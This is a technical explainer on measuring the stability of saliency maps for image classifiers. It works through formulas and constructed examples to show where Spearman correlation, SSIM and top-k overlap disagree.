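# Why rank correlation and structural similarity of saliency maps can disagree about explanation stability

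## Saliency maps and the three ways of comparing them

A saliency map is an array of numbers with the same layout as an image. Each number indicates how much one pixel, or one colour value of one pixel, mattered to a neural network's output, usually its score for the class it predicted. Displayed as a heat map, the array can show whether the network based the label "dog" on the dog's muzzle or on the lawn behind it. Engineers use saliency maps to debug image classifiers, and practitioners in medical imaging and autonomous driving consult them before deploying a model. Many papers call them "attribution maps", and the procedure that produces one is called an attribution method.

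A saliency map is a poor basis for decisions if it changes completely when the image has hardly changed. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) imagine a clinician who uses the map to choose where to take a biopsy. The map for a second image, which looks identical and gets the same diagnosis, highlights a different spot. To measure how easily this happens, researchers compute the map before and after a small change to the image and score how similar the two maps are. They usually use Spearman rank correlation, the structural similarity index (SSIM) or the overlap between the pixels with the highest saliency. These scores can differ widely for the same pair of maps because each formula compares them differently.

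### How the maps are made

Here $x$ is the image, as a list of numbers, and $S(x)$ is the network's score for one class, before the final step that turns scores into probabilities. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) collects the formulas for most of the common methods. The simplest is the gradient, $\partial S/\partial x$, which gives, for each input value, the rate at which the class score changes when that value alone changes a little. Gradient times input multiplies each gradient value by the matching input value, so a pixel with value zero gets zero in the map even if changing it would change the class score.

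Integrated Gradients deals with saturation, where a feature has already pushed the class score about as high as it will go and the gradient has flattened out to almost nothing. The method averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image $b$, typically all black, to the real image, and multiplies by the difference between the two. With $g_j$ for the gradient of $S$ with respect to input value $j$, the score of that value is

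$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j-b_j)\int_0^1 g_j\big(b+t\,(x-b)\big)\,dt$$

Guided Backpropagation alters the gradient calculation itself. Many image networks use many ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. The method sets negative gradients to zero at each of these units during the backward pass, so only positive gradients continue towards the image.

Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer rather than at the pixels. The feature maps in this layer are small grids that still correspond roughly to places in the image. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero. The resulting map is coarse: in the benchmark from *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026), which uses images of 224 × 224 pixels, Grad-CAM starts from a grid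 of 7 × 7 cells. Interpolation then enlarges the grid, so each cell corresponds to a square of 1,024 pixels.

LIME treats the network as a black box. It divides the image into segments, hides random subsets of them, records how the prediction changes, and fits a linear model to the results. Each segment's coefficient becomes the score of every pixel in it. With Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's settings, an image has about 100 segments, so about 500 pixels share each score. Because the subsets are random, two runs on the same image can produce different maps.

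Two common methods combine saliency maps. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several copies of an image, each with random noise added, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, pixel by pixel.

The maps differ in texture as well as in meaning. Gradient maps tend to be grainy, Grad-CAM maps show a few soft blobs, and LIME maps are made of flat patches. A similarity score that gives sensible results on one texture may not do so on another.

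### Stability and faithfulness

Explanation stability is the degree to which a saliency map stays the same when the input changes slightly and the prediction does not. Ghorbani and colleagues call an interpretation fragile if someone can make a second image that looks the same and receives the same label, yet gets a substantially different map. If the label changes, there is little point in comparing the maps, because $S$ is normally the score of the predicted class and the two maps would describe different functions. For this reason, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar discard every pair of images on which the network's top class differs. Their filter checks only the top class, so a pair would pass even if the network were far less confident about the second image.

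Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how well it captures the model's true decision process, from its robustness, which is how much it tends to change when the input does. They also found that what one paper calls robustness, another calls stability or even fidelity.

A saliency map can be stable and wrong. A method that returned the same bullseye for every image would get a perfect stability score, but its maps would contain no information about the network. In *The Generalizability of Explanations*, Tan (2023) judges attribution methods by whether a second network can learn to predict their maps, and had to add a separate check for this case.

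A saliency map can also be unstable but accurate. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a deep network's decision boundary is made up of roughly straight pieces, and that a tiny step from one piece to the next can change the gradient's direction. When it does, an accurate gradient map has to change abruptly too. But Subhash and colleagues note that some methods produce explanations that change faster than the function itself, and in that case the method is at fault.

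### What can stay the same

Calling two saliency maps "the same" can mean three things. It can mean that they rank all the pixels in the same order of importance, which Spearman correlation measures. It can mean that they have the same local pattern, with ridges, blobs and gaps in the same places and at similar relative strength, which SSIM measures. Or it can mean only that they share the same few most important pixels, which top-k overlap measures. Two maps with identical rankings also share the same top pixels, but maps with nearly identical rankings may not. Even an identical ranking doesn't guarantee that the local pattern is the same.

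### Spearman correlation

Charles Spearman published his rank correlation coefficient in 1904, in a paper on measuring the association between two things. Ghorbani and colleagues adopted it because attribution methods in effect rank an image's features. Tan gives a similar reason, that people comparing explanations may care more about the ranking than the specific values.

To compute it, replace each pixel's score by its rank among the $n$ pixels of its map, from 1 for the lowest to $n$ for the highest. Then take the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of ranks:

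$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(r,s)}{\mathrm{sd}(r)\,\mathrm{sd}(s)}$$

Here $r$ and $s$ are the lists of ranks in the first and second map, sd is the standard deviation of a list, and cov is the covariance: for each pixel, multiply the two ranks' distances from their averages, then take the mean of the products. When no two pixels in a map have equal scores, this reduces to the shorter form that appears in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), with $d_j$ for the difference between the two ranks of pixel $j$:

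$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Doubling every score does not change the rank correlation $\rho$, because the ranks stay the same. $\rho$ also does not depend on pixel location, so shuffling the pixels of both maps in the same way would leave it unchanged.

The coefficient runs from −1, for an exact reversal, to +1, with a chance level of 0. Adebayo and colleagues checked the chance level by comparing gradient maps of 50 photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, with maps of random noise. The average correlation was −0.0005 on signed scores and 0.0003 on absolute ones. Some papers report a rescaled version. The supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (2026) gives the conversion as $(\rho+1)/2$, which moves chance to 0.5, so a rescaled value of 0.6 is a correlation of 0.2.

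For two maps with unrelated, random orders, $\rho$ varies around 0 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, where $n$ is the number of independent scores in each map. This is 0.004 for 50,176 separate pixels but 0.14 for the 49 cells of a Grad-CAM grid, and enlarging the grid to image size adds no information. If two unrelated maps both have higher scores at the centre of the picture, their $\rho$ will be above 0 on average.

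Rank correlation needs a rule for tied pixels. The textbook rule gives them the average of the ranks they occupy. A program can also compute ranks by sorting twice, as Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar do, but then tied pixels get different ranks, in whatever order the sorting routine leaves them. If two six-pixel maps are zero everywhere except for a positive score at the fifth pixel in one and the sixth in the other, average ranks give a correlation of −0.2. A sort that leaves ties in reading order gives 0.94, because the four pixels that are zero in both maps get the same ranks in each. Grad-CAM can produce large tied regions because it sets negative totals to zero, and LIME produces them by design.

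### SSIM

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) introduced SSIM in *Image Quality Assessment* to predict how good a distorted picture looks to a person, and tested it against human ratings of 344 images compressed with JPEG and JPEG2000. The usual measure at the time, mean squared error, averages the squared pixel differences regardless of how they are arranged. To show this weakness, Wang and colleagues distorted a photograph of boats in five ways that all gave the same mean squared error. SSIM was 0.99 for the copy with shifted brightness and 0.92 for the one with stretched contrast, but about 0.70 for the blurred copy and the heavily compressed one. A simple correction would nearly restore the first two copies, but the other two had permanently lost detail.

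The formula applies to a small window at the same place in both maps. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the mean scores in the window, $v_1$ and $v_2$ the variances, and $w$ the covariance, which is positive when the two maps rise and fall together. SSIM is the product of two fractions:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = M \times V, \qquad M = \frac{2m_1m_2+C_1}{m_1^2+m_2^2+C_1}, \qquad V = \frac{2w+C_2}{v_1+v_2+C_2}$$

$M$ compares average brightness, which in a saliency map means average importance. $V$ compares contrast and structure together, and it approaches 1 only if the two maps' scores vary together and by similar amounts. The window then slides across the maps, usually one pixel at a time, and the mean of all the local values is the SSIM of the pair. Sliding the window makes the score spatial, because the positions of pixels within a window don't affect its local value, just as they don't affect Spearman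 correlation.

The stabilising constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep the denominators from approaching zero when the means or variances do. They are usually set to $(0.01L)^2$ and $(0.03L)^2$, where $L$ is the range of possible pixel values, so for maps scaled from 0 to 1 they are 0.0001 and 0.0009. These values are negligible where a map varies a lot, but they can dominate where it is nearly flat. For two unrelated patches with equal means and no covariance, the local SSIM is 0.0009/0.0209, or about 0.04, if the standard deviation in each is 0.1. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the local SSIM rises to 0.0009/0.0011, or about 0.82, even though the patches are still unrelated.

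SSIM ranges from −1 to 1 and is negative where one map rises as the other falls. The supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* incorrectly gives the range as 0 to 1, but the covariance in the formula can be negative.

The chance level of SSIM is harder to state. In the noise comparison by Adebayo and colleagues, SSIM averaged 0.0003 between gradient maps and random noise, and 0.0008 between two maps of uniform noise. This is consistent with a theorem in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), which shows that the expected absolute SSIM is lowest when a random map has no covariance with the original. Chance is therefore about 0 for grainy maps. It can be far higher for maps with large flat areas, as the patches above show, so the only safe way to determine it is to measure SSIM between unrelated maps from the same method.

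*Uncertainty Gating* uses rank correlation for tabular data and SSIM for images, because images are inherently spatial. That is a fair reason to want a spatial score, but researchers dispute whether SSIM matches what people see, so Tan reports it only as a reference.

### Top-k overlap

The third score keeps only the $k$ highest-scoring pixels of each map and counts how many the two sets share. Ghorbani and colleagues use it because in many settings nobody is interested in the rest. The idea comes from comparing lists and sets in general. If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the two sets, one can divide the shared pixels by $k$, which gives the intersection share $I$, or by the number of pixels that appear in either set, which gives the Jaccard index $J$:

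$$I = \frac{|T_1 \cap T_2|}{k}, \qquad J = \frac{|T_1 \cap T_2|}{|T_1 \cup T_2|} = \frac{I}{2-I}$$

The overlap between the top pixels of two maps can be measured as the fraction that survive, $I$, or as the Jaccard index, $J$. Both run from 0 to 1, but they are not interchangeable. When half the top pixels survive, $I$ is 0.5 and $J$ is 0.33.

For two unrelated maps, the expected intersection share is the fraction of pixels selected. Tan keeps the top 25% of pixels, so the share expected by chance is 0.25. In one of Tan's experiments, a network was trained to reproduce LIME maps built from only ten random samples each. Its top-25% agreement settled at 26% and its Spearman correlation at 0.02, so it learned almost nothing. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar keep 100 values out of 150,528, so chance is about 0.0007 for the intersection share and half that for Jaccard. An intersection share of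 0.3 would be barely above chance in Tan's setting but more than 400 times chance in theirs.

Ties are a problem here too. If LIME's highest-scoring segment holds 500 pixels and $k$ is 100, the sorting routine determines which 100 of them count.

### A worked example

In this example, two maps each have six pixels in two rows of three (a, b, c above d, e, f), with scores that already run from 0 to 1.

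| Pixel | Score, map 1 | Score, map 2 | Rank, map 1 | Rank, map 2 | Rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| b | 0.6 | 0.7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| d | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| e | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| f | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For Spearman, the squared rank differences add up to 2, and $n(n^2-1)$ is 6 × 35 = 210. So $\rho$ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.94.

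We compute SSIM with one window covering the whole map. The means are 0.4 and 0.5, the variances (dividing by 6) are 0.1167 and 0.1267, and the covariance is 0.1167. The term with the means is 0.4001/0.4101 = 0.976, and the term with the variances and covariance is 0.2342/0.2442 = 0.959. Their product is 0.94 again.

For top-k overlap with $k$ = 2, the top pixels are a and b in map 1, and a and d in map 2. The two sets share one pixel of two, so $I$ is 0.5, and one of the three that appear in either set, so $J$ is 0.33. With $k$ = 1 or $k$ = 3 the overlap would be perfect, because b and d have swapped second and third place and the swap affects the overlap only when the cutoff falls between them.

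### Choices made before scoring

Each study fixes several settings before it computes anything, and they differ a good deal.

| Study | Sign of the scores | Scaling | SSIM window | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | absolute | divided by their sum | SSIM not used | 1,000 |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Spearman both ways, SSIM signed | −1 to 1 | 5 × 5 | top-k not used |
| Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar | as the method outputs them | 0 to 1, for SSIM | 11 × 11 | 100 |

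Sign matters because many methods give negative scores to pixels that counted against the class. Taking absolute values merges evidence for and against the class into plain importance. If we reverse the sign of every score in map 1 above, the Spearman correlation with the original is −1 on the signed scores and +1 on the absolute ones. Yet SSIM on the signed scores, with the same constants, is 0.99, because the mean and the covariance both change sign and the two minus signs cancel. Wang and colleagues defined SSIM for non-negative signals, and it can give results like this when some scores are negative.

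Min-max normalisation, which rescales each map so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, can reverse this result. For the same reversed pair, it lowers SSIM from 0.99 to −0.92. Spearman correlation and top-k overlap do not change, because the rescaling preserves the order of the scores. Min-max normalisation is also sensitive to outliers. A single pixel scoring ten times higher than all the others squeezes the remaining scores into the bottom tenth of the scale and cuts their variance a hundredfold, towards the range in which $C_2$ dominates.

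A 224 × 224 colour image has 50,176 pixels but 150,528 colour values, and a gradient gives each pixel separate scores for red, green and blue. One can rank all the scores or first merge them into one per pixel, for instance by adding their absolute values. Grad-CAM gives only one score per location. If a program copies that score into three channels so that all maps have the same shape, every score ties with its two copies, and the "top 100" covers about 34 locations.

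The SSIM window sets the scale of the patterns being compared. A 5 × 5 or 11 × 11 window would fit inside a single enlarged Grad-CAM cell, which is 32 pixels wide and contains little more than a smooth slope. In a top-k comparison, $k$ also sets a scale, but as a number of pixels rather than a distance. Changing $k$ changes both the score and the score expected by chance, so a top-k score is almost impossible to interpret without both $k$ and the total number of values.

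## How far the scores can diverge on the same pair of maps

In the six-pixel example, Spearman correlation and SSIM were both 0.94, but on other pairs of maps one score can be close to its maximum while another is at or below its chance level. Constructed maps show this more clearly than maps from a real network because one can change a single property at a time. Except for figures credited to a source, the numbers below are calculated directly from the formulas for the three scores. These calculations show that such disagreements are possible but don't measure how often they occur.

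### The top pixels and the ranking as a whole

Suppose a map has $n$ pixels and no ties, and let $q = k/n$ be the fraction of pixels that counts as the top. In the second map, the top $k$ pixels trade places with the next $k$, and each group keeps its internal order. None of the original top pixels is still in the top $k$, so the overlap is 0. But only $2k$ pixels have moved, each by $k$ ranks, so the squared rank differences add up to $2k^3$. The short Spearman formula then gives

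$$\rho = 1-\frac{12k^3}{n(n^2-1)} \approx 1-12q^3$$

With $n = 6$ and $k = 1$, the exact version gives 0.94, as in the six-pixel example. With the top 1,000 of 50,176 pixels, $q$ is about 2% and $\rho$ is 0.9999. The rankings are almost identical overall, but the two maps have none of their top 1,000 pixels in common.

No pair of maps with zero overlap can have a higher correlation than this. The $k$ pixels that leave the top $k$ must fall by at least $k^2$ ranks in total, and their replacements must rise by at least as much. The sum of squared rank changes is smallest when all $2k$ pixels move the same distance, as they do in the swap.

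The opposite gap is just as easy to produce. Leave the top $k$ pixels as they are and shuffle the other $m = n-k$ at random. The overlap is now 1. The squared rank differences of $m$ shuffled pixels add up, on average, to $m(m^2-1)/6$, so

$$\rho \approx 1-(1-q)^3$$

At $q$ = 2%, $\rho$ is 0.06, barely above chance. Reversing the order of the lower pixels instead of shuffling them doubles the sum of squared rank differences, and $\rho$ becomes about $1-2(1-q)^3$, or −0.88. Two maps can therefore share the same top 1,000 pixels and still rank nearly all the others in opposite order.

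| Pixels that count as the top | Top swaps with the next $k$ (overlap 0) | Top stays, rest shuffled (overlap 1) | Top stays, rest reversed (overlap 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 150,528 | $\rho$ = 1.0000 | $\rho$ = 0.002 | $\rho$ = −0.996 |
| 1,000 of 50,176 | $\rho$ = 0.9999 | $\rho$ = 0.06 | $\rho$ = −0.88 |
| 25% | $\rho$ = 0.81 | $\rho$ = 0.58 | $\rho$ = 0.16 |

The gaps are so wide because Spearman correlation weights every pixel equally, so the top 2% have little effect on it. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar use the top 100 of 150,528 values, and at that cutoff the overlap puts almost no limit on the correlation. At Tan's cutoff of 25%, the two scores constrain each other. If the overlap is perfect there, $\rho$ cannot fall below 0.125, even if the order reverses both within the top quarter and among the remaining pixels.

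Switching to Kendall's $\tau$, another rank correlation, doesn't remove the gap between the scores. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* prefers it for rankings in individual explanations of tabular data, describing it as more sensitive to local inversions. Without ties, Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pixel pairs that are in the same order in both maps, minus the share that are in opposite orders. The swap changes the order of only $k^2$ pairs, so $\tau$ is about $1-4q^2$, or 0.998 at 2%.

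The scores can diverge similarly on maps from real networks. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (Bok, Waseda and colleagues, 2026) found Jaccard overlaps below 0.1 for the top 1% of pixels alongside moderate but highly variable Spearman correlations. However, it compared maps from different models rather than maps before and after a small change.

### A hot spot on a reversed background

SSIM can agree with either of the other two scores. For example, a 16-pixel map might have twelve background pixels with values of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.12, and four hot pixels with values of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. A second map keeps the values of the hot pixels but reverses the order of the background values, so the pixel that had 0.01 now has 0.12.

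The top-4 overlap is 1. Reversing the other twelve ranks gives squared differences that sum to 12 × 143/3 = 572. With $n(n^2-1)$ = 16 × 255 = 4,080, Spearman's $\rho$ is 1 − (6 × 572)/4,080 ≈ 0.16.

For SSIM with a single window over the whole map, both means are 0.261, so $M$ is 1. Both variances are 0.1196 and the covariance is 0.1178. With the usual constants for maps scaled from 0 to 1,

$$V = \frac{2(0.1178)+0.0009}{2(0.1196)+0.0009} = 0.985$$

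SSIM is high because it is computed from the pixels' saliency values, not their ranks. Nearly all the variance in this map comes from the difference in value between the hot pixels and the background. Differences among the background pixels contribute 0.75% of it, and reversing them changes the sign of that share, which lowers SSIM by about 1.5%. The same background pixels occupy twelve of the sixteen ranks, so reversing them lowers the rank correlation much more.

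Windowed SSIM would judge the background separately. Take a window that contains the twelve background pixels and nothing else. The variance inside it is 0.00119 in both maps and the covariance is −0.00119, so

$$V = \frac{-0.00238+0.0009}{0.00238+0.0009} = -0.45$$

In a full-size map with one compact hot spot, most windows contain only background. If 95% of them scored −0.45 and the rest 0.985, the mean would be −0.38. The single-window score agrees with the top-4 overlap, while the windowed score is even lower than the Spearman correlation.

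This result depends heavily on how faint the background is. If we divide the background scores by ten, so that they run from 0.001 to 0.012, and reverse them again, the Spearman correlation is still 0.16 and the top-4 overlap is still 1. But the variances in the background window are now only 0.0000119, far below $C_2$, and its SSIM is 0.95, even though the order of its pixels is exactly reversed.

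### Why quiet backgrounds look stable

The same thing happens when the two backgrounds have nothing to do with each other, like the unrelated patches described earlier. For noise with equal means and a standard deviation of $s$ in both maps, the local score is approximately

$$\mathrm{SSIM} \approx \frac{C_2}{2s^2+C_2}$$

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* proves that noise minimises the expected SSIM. Its theorem uses the same expression as an upper bound, with separate variances for the two maps. The minimum still exceeds 0.5 when $s$ is below 0.021, about 2% of the map's range, while Spearman correlation is 0 on average at every noise level.

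| Standard deviation of the noise | Spearman | SSIM with $C_2$ = 0.0009 | SSIM with $C_2$ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.005 |

The last column corresponds to lowering $K_2$, the factor 0.03 in $C_2 = (0.03L)^2$, to 0.01. *DSSIM* (2022), which adapts SSIM to floating-point data, found that the constants could change the result on climate data, and that $K_2$ mattered more than $K_1$, the corresponding factor in $C_1$. A wrong value for $L$ also changes the SSIM. If a program uses $L = 2$, the range for saliency values from −1 to 1, when the values run from 0 to 1, $C_2$ is four times too large. Unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 then has an SSIM of 0.67 instead of 0.33.

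This problem affects almost all of a peaky map, which has a few very high scores and a faint background. Suppose a 224 × 224 map has a 32 × 32 hot spot and background noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A second map has the same hot spot but an unrelated background with the same mean and standard deviation. An 11 × 11 window has 214 × 214 = 45,796 possible positions and touches the hot spot in 42 × 42 = 1,764 of them. The windows that touch the hot spot score about 1 and the others about 0.82, so the mean SSIM is about 0.83. Spearman correlation is about 0.06, as in the shuffling example.

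When the hot spot, the only important region of the map, moves to the opposite corner in the second map, 3,528 windows (7.7% of the total) touch its old or new position. Even if they all score 0, the mean SSIM is still 0.923 × 0.82, or about 0.76. This is just 0.07 lower than before the move, but the overlap between the top 1,000 pixels has dropped from 1 to 0, and Spearman correlation is now approximately 0.

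These figures are relevant to real stability tests because Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar use the same scaling, constants and window. They also average SSIM, the rescaled Spearman correlation and the top-100 Jaccard index into one composite score. The pair with the moved hot spot would score (0.76 + 0.50 + 0)/3 = 0.42, although the two maps share only their general texture. If a background is exactly zero in both maps, every window within it has an SSIM of 1.

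A faint background does not always raise SSIM, though. $M$ compares the average levels of the two backgrounds, and when both are near 0, even a small difference lowers it sharply. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) demonstrates this with plain grey images on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A difference of 2 hardly changes SSIM between two mid-grey or nearly white images. Between black and nearly black, the same difference is barely visible to people but lowers SSIM to 0.62, according to the formula.

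Suppose the background of a saliency map has a mean of 0.01 before the change and 0.03 after it. $M$ is then 0.0007/0.0011, or 0.64. For unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, this lowers SSIM to 0.52, from 0.82 with equal means. If the means were 0.49 and 0.51 instead, $M$ would be 0.999 and SSIM would stay at 0.82.

Whether the map keeps the sign of the scores therefore affects SSIM even when the background scores are tiny. In a signed map with equally strong positive and negative extremes, min-max normalisation moves a score of zero to 0.5, where small differences in level have little effect on $M$. In a map of absolute values, zero stays at the bottom of the scale, where such differences have a large effect on it.

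### Same order, different values

*Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2023) points out that Spearman correlation and top-k overlap depend only on the order of the attribution scores. Both measures therefore miss any change to the heat map that preserves this order, however large.

If the scores in a 16-pixel map rise in equal steps from 1/16 to 1, and a second map cubes each score, the order stays the same, so Spearman correlation and top-k overlap are both 1. But cubing lowers every score below 1, for example from 0.5 to 0.125. The mean falls from 0.531 to 0.282, which gives $M$ = 0.83. The variances are 0.0830 and 0.0964 and the covariance is 0.0826, which gives $V$ = 0.92. Single-window SSIM is the product, 0.76. Scaling both maps to run from 0 to 1 raises SSIM only to 0.79.

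In the full SSIM formula, $V$ is the product of a contrast factor, which compares the standard deviations, and a structure factor. *Understanding SSIM* notes that without its stabilising constant, the structure factor is the Pearson correlation of the scores in the window. Spearman correlation is also a Pearson correlation, but of ranks, and over the whole map. In the cubed ramp, the Pearson correlation of the scores is 0.92 and the contrast factor is almost 1, so most of the drop in SSIM comes from the lower mean, and a smaller part from the bend in the curve.

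An outlier can cause a much larger drop. Suppose a map runs from 0 to 1, and after the small change its highest pixel has grown from 1 to 10 while all the others have stayed the same. Min-max normalisation then shrinks every other score in the second map to a tenth of what it was. In a window without the outlier, where the scores are large enough for the constants to be negligible,

$$M = V = \frac{2 \times 0.1}{1+0.1^2} = 0.198$$

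and SSIM is 0.198², or about 0.04. Spearman correlation and top-k overlap are both 1. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in the original window, the constants barely matter and SSIM is still 0.04. In a faint part of the map, with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01, they raise it to 0.33.

The rank scores stay high even if the outlier was not the highest pixel before the change. If the lowest pixel jumps to first place, every other pixel moves down by one rank, and $\rho$ = 1 − 6/(n+1), which is 0.9999 for 50,176 pixels. At most one of the top 1,000 pixels drops out, so the top-k share is at least 0.999. A single stray pixel therefore barely changes the rank scores, but min-max normalisation spreads its effect across the map.

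Without the rescaling, SSIM would also be nearly unaffected. An 11 × 11 window covers any given pixel in at most 121 positions. All other windows would contain the same scores in both maps and have an SSIM of 1, so the average over a 224 × 224 map would be above 0.99.

Other ways of scaling are less sensitive to a stray pixel. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* normalises maps by their second moment, which is the average squared score. Suppose each map is divided by the square root of that average, and the square root is originally 0.3. If one pixel grows from 1 to 10, all the other scores shrink by only about 1%. The protection is weakest for very peaky maps, where it is most needed. If the square root is originally 0.05, the same change shrinks the other scores by about a quarter.

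An outlier in one map can make a stable explanation look unstable. When both maps contain an outlier, SSIM can instead make an unstable explanation look stable, because normalisation compresses the remaining scores. If it reduces the standard deviation of two unrelated backgrounds from 0.1 to 0.01, their SSIM rises from about 0.04 to about 0.82, provided the means are equal.

If two maps with non-negative saliency scores rank all their pixels in the same order, their SSIM is always above 0, because the order is also the same inside every window and the covariance there cannot be negative. The outlier example shows how close to 0 SSIM can still get. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) notes that SSIM equals 1 only if the two images are identical, so a score of 1 guarantees identical rankings. A score slightly below 1 does not guarantee even similar rankings. If a background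 with a standard deviation of 0.001 is reversed, a background window scores 0.996, while the Spearman correlation over a map with a 2% hot spot is −0.88.

### Scrambled pixels

Scrambling the pixels of both maps in the same way changes neither Spearman correlation nor top-k overlap, because every pixel keeps its rank in each map. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, list the same independence from pixel position among the hidden assumptions of mean squared error.

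Single-window SSIM is also unaffected by scrambling, but windowed SSIM can change completely. For example, suppose the scores in a 224 × 224 map alternate in a checkerboard pattern, between 0 and 0.2 in the left half and between 0.8 and 1 in the right half. The second map is the same except that the two values in each half are swapped.

With average ranks for ties, Spearman correlation is 0.6, because both maps rank the right half above the left but order the pixels within each half oppositely. The overlap between the top quarters is 0, because the pixels at 1 in one map are at 0.8 in the other. Inside either half, the variance is 0.01 and the covariance is −0.01, so the structural similarity in an 11 × 11 window is (−0.02 + 0.0009)/(0.02 + 0.0009) = −0.91. A few windows straddle the middle and score much higher, raising the map's average to −0.83.

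Scrambling both maps in the same way gives each window a mixture of pixels from the two halves. The variance is about 0.17, the covariance about 0.15, and SSIM about 0.88. Spearman correlation is still 0.6, and the overlap between the top quarters remains 0.

The scrambled maps agree better in each window because the windows now contain the large contrast between important and unimportant regions. In the original layout, most windows were too small to include both kinds of region. Windowed SSIM measures spatial agreement only at the scale of its window, so two maps can agree about the broad layout of the image without that agreement raising $V$.

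### Smooth maps

Small windows have another weakness on smooth maps. A gentle slope varies so little inside each window that $C_2$ can hide even a complete reversal of the slope. *Understanding SSIM* compares an image that changes steadily from one side to the other with its mirror image. Mirroring reverses every slope, so the structure factor should be strongly negative. It was 0.86 for images of 256 × 256 pixels, −0.10 at 64 × 64 and −0.90 at 16 × 16. The smaller images changed more from pixel to pixel, so the variance inside the window was large enough to outweigh $C_2$.

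For a mirrored ramp, Spearman correlation is −1 at every size, which indicates an exact reversal. $M$ also lowers the SSIM of the 256-pixel pair, because the ends of the ramp have very different brightness in the two images. But the mean SSIM is still about 0.5, which indicates moderate agreement.

Part of the 0.86 comes from how the window weights its pixels. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* defines SSIM with an adjustable weight for each position in the window, and compares common implementations with different designs. *Understanding SSIM* uses the original 11 × 11 window, whose weights form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels. Pixels near the centre count most, so the score depends mainly on a short stretch of the slope. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's benchmark uses equal weights, which make the variance in an 11 × 11 window on a straight ramp more than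 four times as large. For the 256-pixel pair, this lowers the structure factor from 0.86 to 0.49. Both programs would report an SSIM with an 11 × 11 window and the standard constants, so these settings don't show which weights were used.

Enlarged Grad-CAM maps consist mostly of such slopes. A change of 0.2 across one 32-pixel cell is about 0.006 per pixel. If two maps have the same average level but slope in opposite directions, an equally weighted 11 × 11 window gives an SSIM of about 0.07 rather than −1. With a change of 0.1, the SSIM would be about 0.64. The overall shape of the hot regions can therefore reverse in places where SSIM barely registers the change.

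### Small shifts

Smoothness also determines how much a small shift of the map changes the scores. Suppose a map consists of independent noise in every pixel, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the whole map moves one pixel to the right. Each pixel is then compared with an unrelated neighbour. Spearman correlation is about 0, SSIM is about 0.04, and the overlap between the top 1,000 of 50,176 pixels is about 2%, which is the chance level. If the map is a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide, the same shift swaps all the light and dark squares, and Spearman correlation becomes −1.

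Another map has a single round blob in the middle, with scores that fall off as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 30 pixels. After a shift of one pixel, Spearman correlation and windowed SSIM are both above 0.99. The top 1,000 pixels form a disc with a radius of about 18 pixels, and the shifted disc still covers 96% of the original. The top 100 pixels form a disc with a radius of less than 6 pixels, and the overlap drops to 89% because a larger share of a small disc lies near its edge, where the shift removes pixels.

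The scores move further apart as the shift grows. If the blob moves by 20 pixels, Spearman correlation is still roughly 0.9, because most pixels that were far from the blob are still far from it. But only a third of the original top 1,000 pixels are still in the top 1,000.

Kamath and colleagues argue that the usual scores penalise small local shifts too heavily and so make explanations look more fragile than they are. They propose counting a top pixel as a match if it lies near a top pixel in the other map. With $S$ and $T$ for the top sets before and after the change, and $N_w$ for the set enlarged by $w$ pixels in every direction, they calculate

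$$\frac{|S \cap N_w(T)|}{k} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{|N_w(S) \cap T|}{k}$$

The left expression, which they call precision, is the share of the original top pixels with a new top pixel nearby. The right expression, which they call recall, is the share of the new top pixels with an original top pixel nearby. With $w = 0$, both equal the ordinary intersection share.

In one of their examples, the maps for a photograph of a flower and a deliberately altered copy shared only 14% of their top 1,000 pixels. Precision was 0.37 and recall 0.25 with 3 × 3 neighbourhoods, rising to 0.62 and 0.40 with 5 × 5 neighbourhoods. Many of the pixels that seemed to have disappeared had a replacement one or two pixels away. However, recall was lower than precision, so a good part of the new top pixels appeared where there had been none before.

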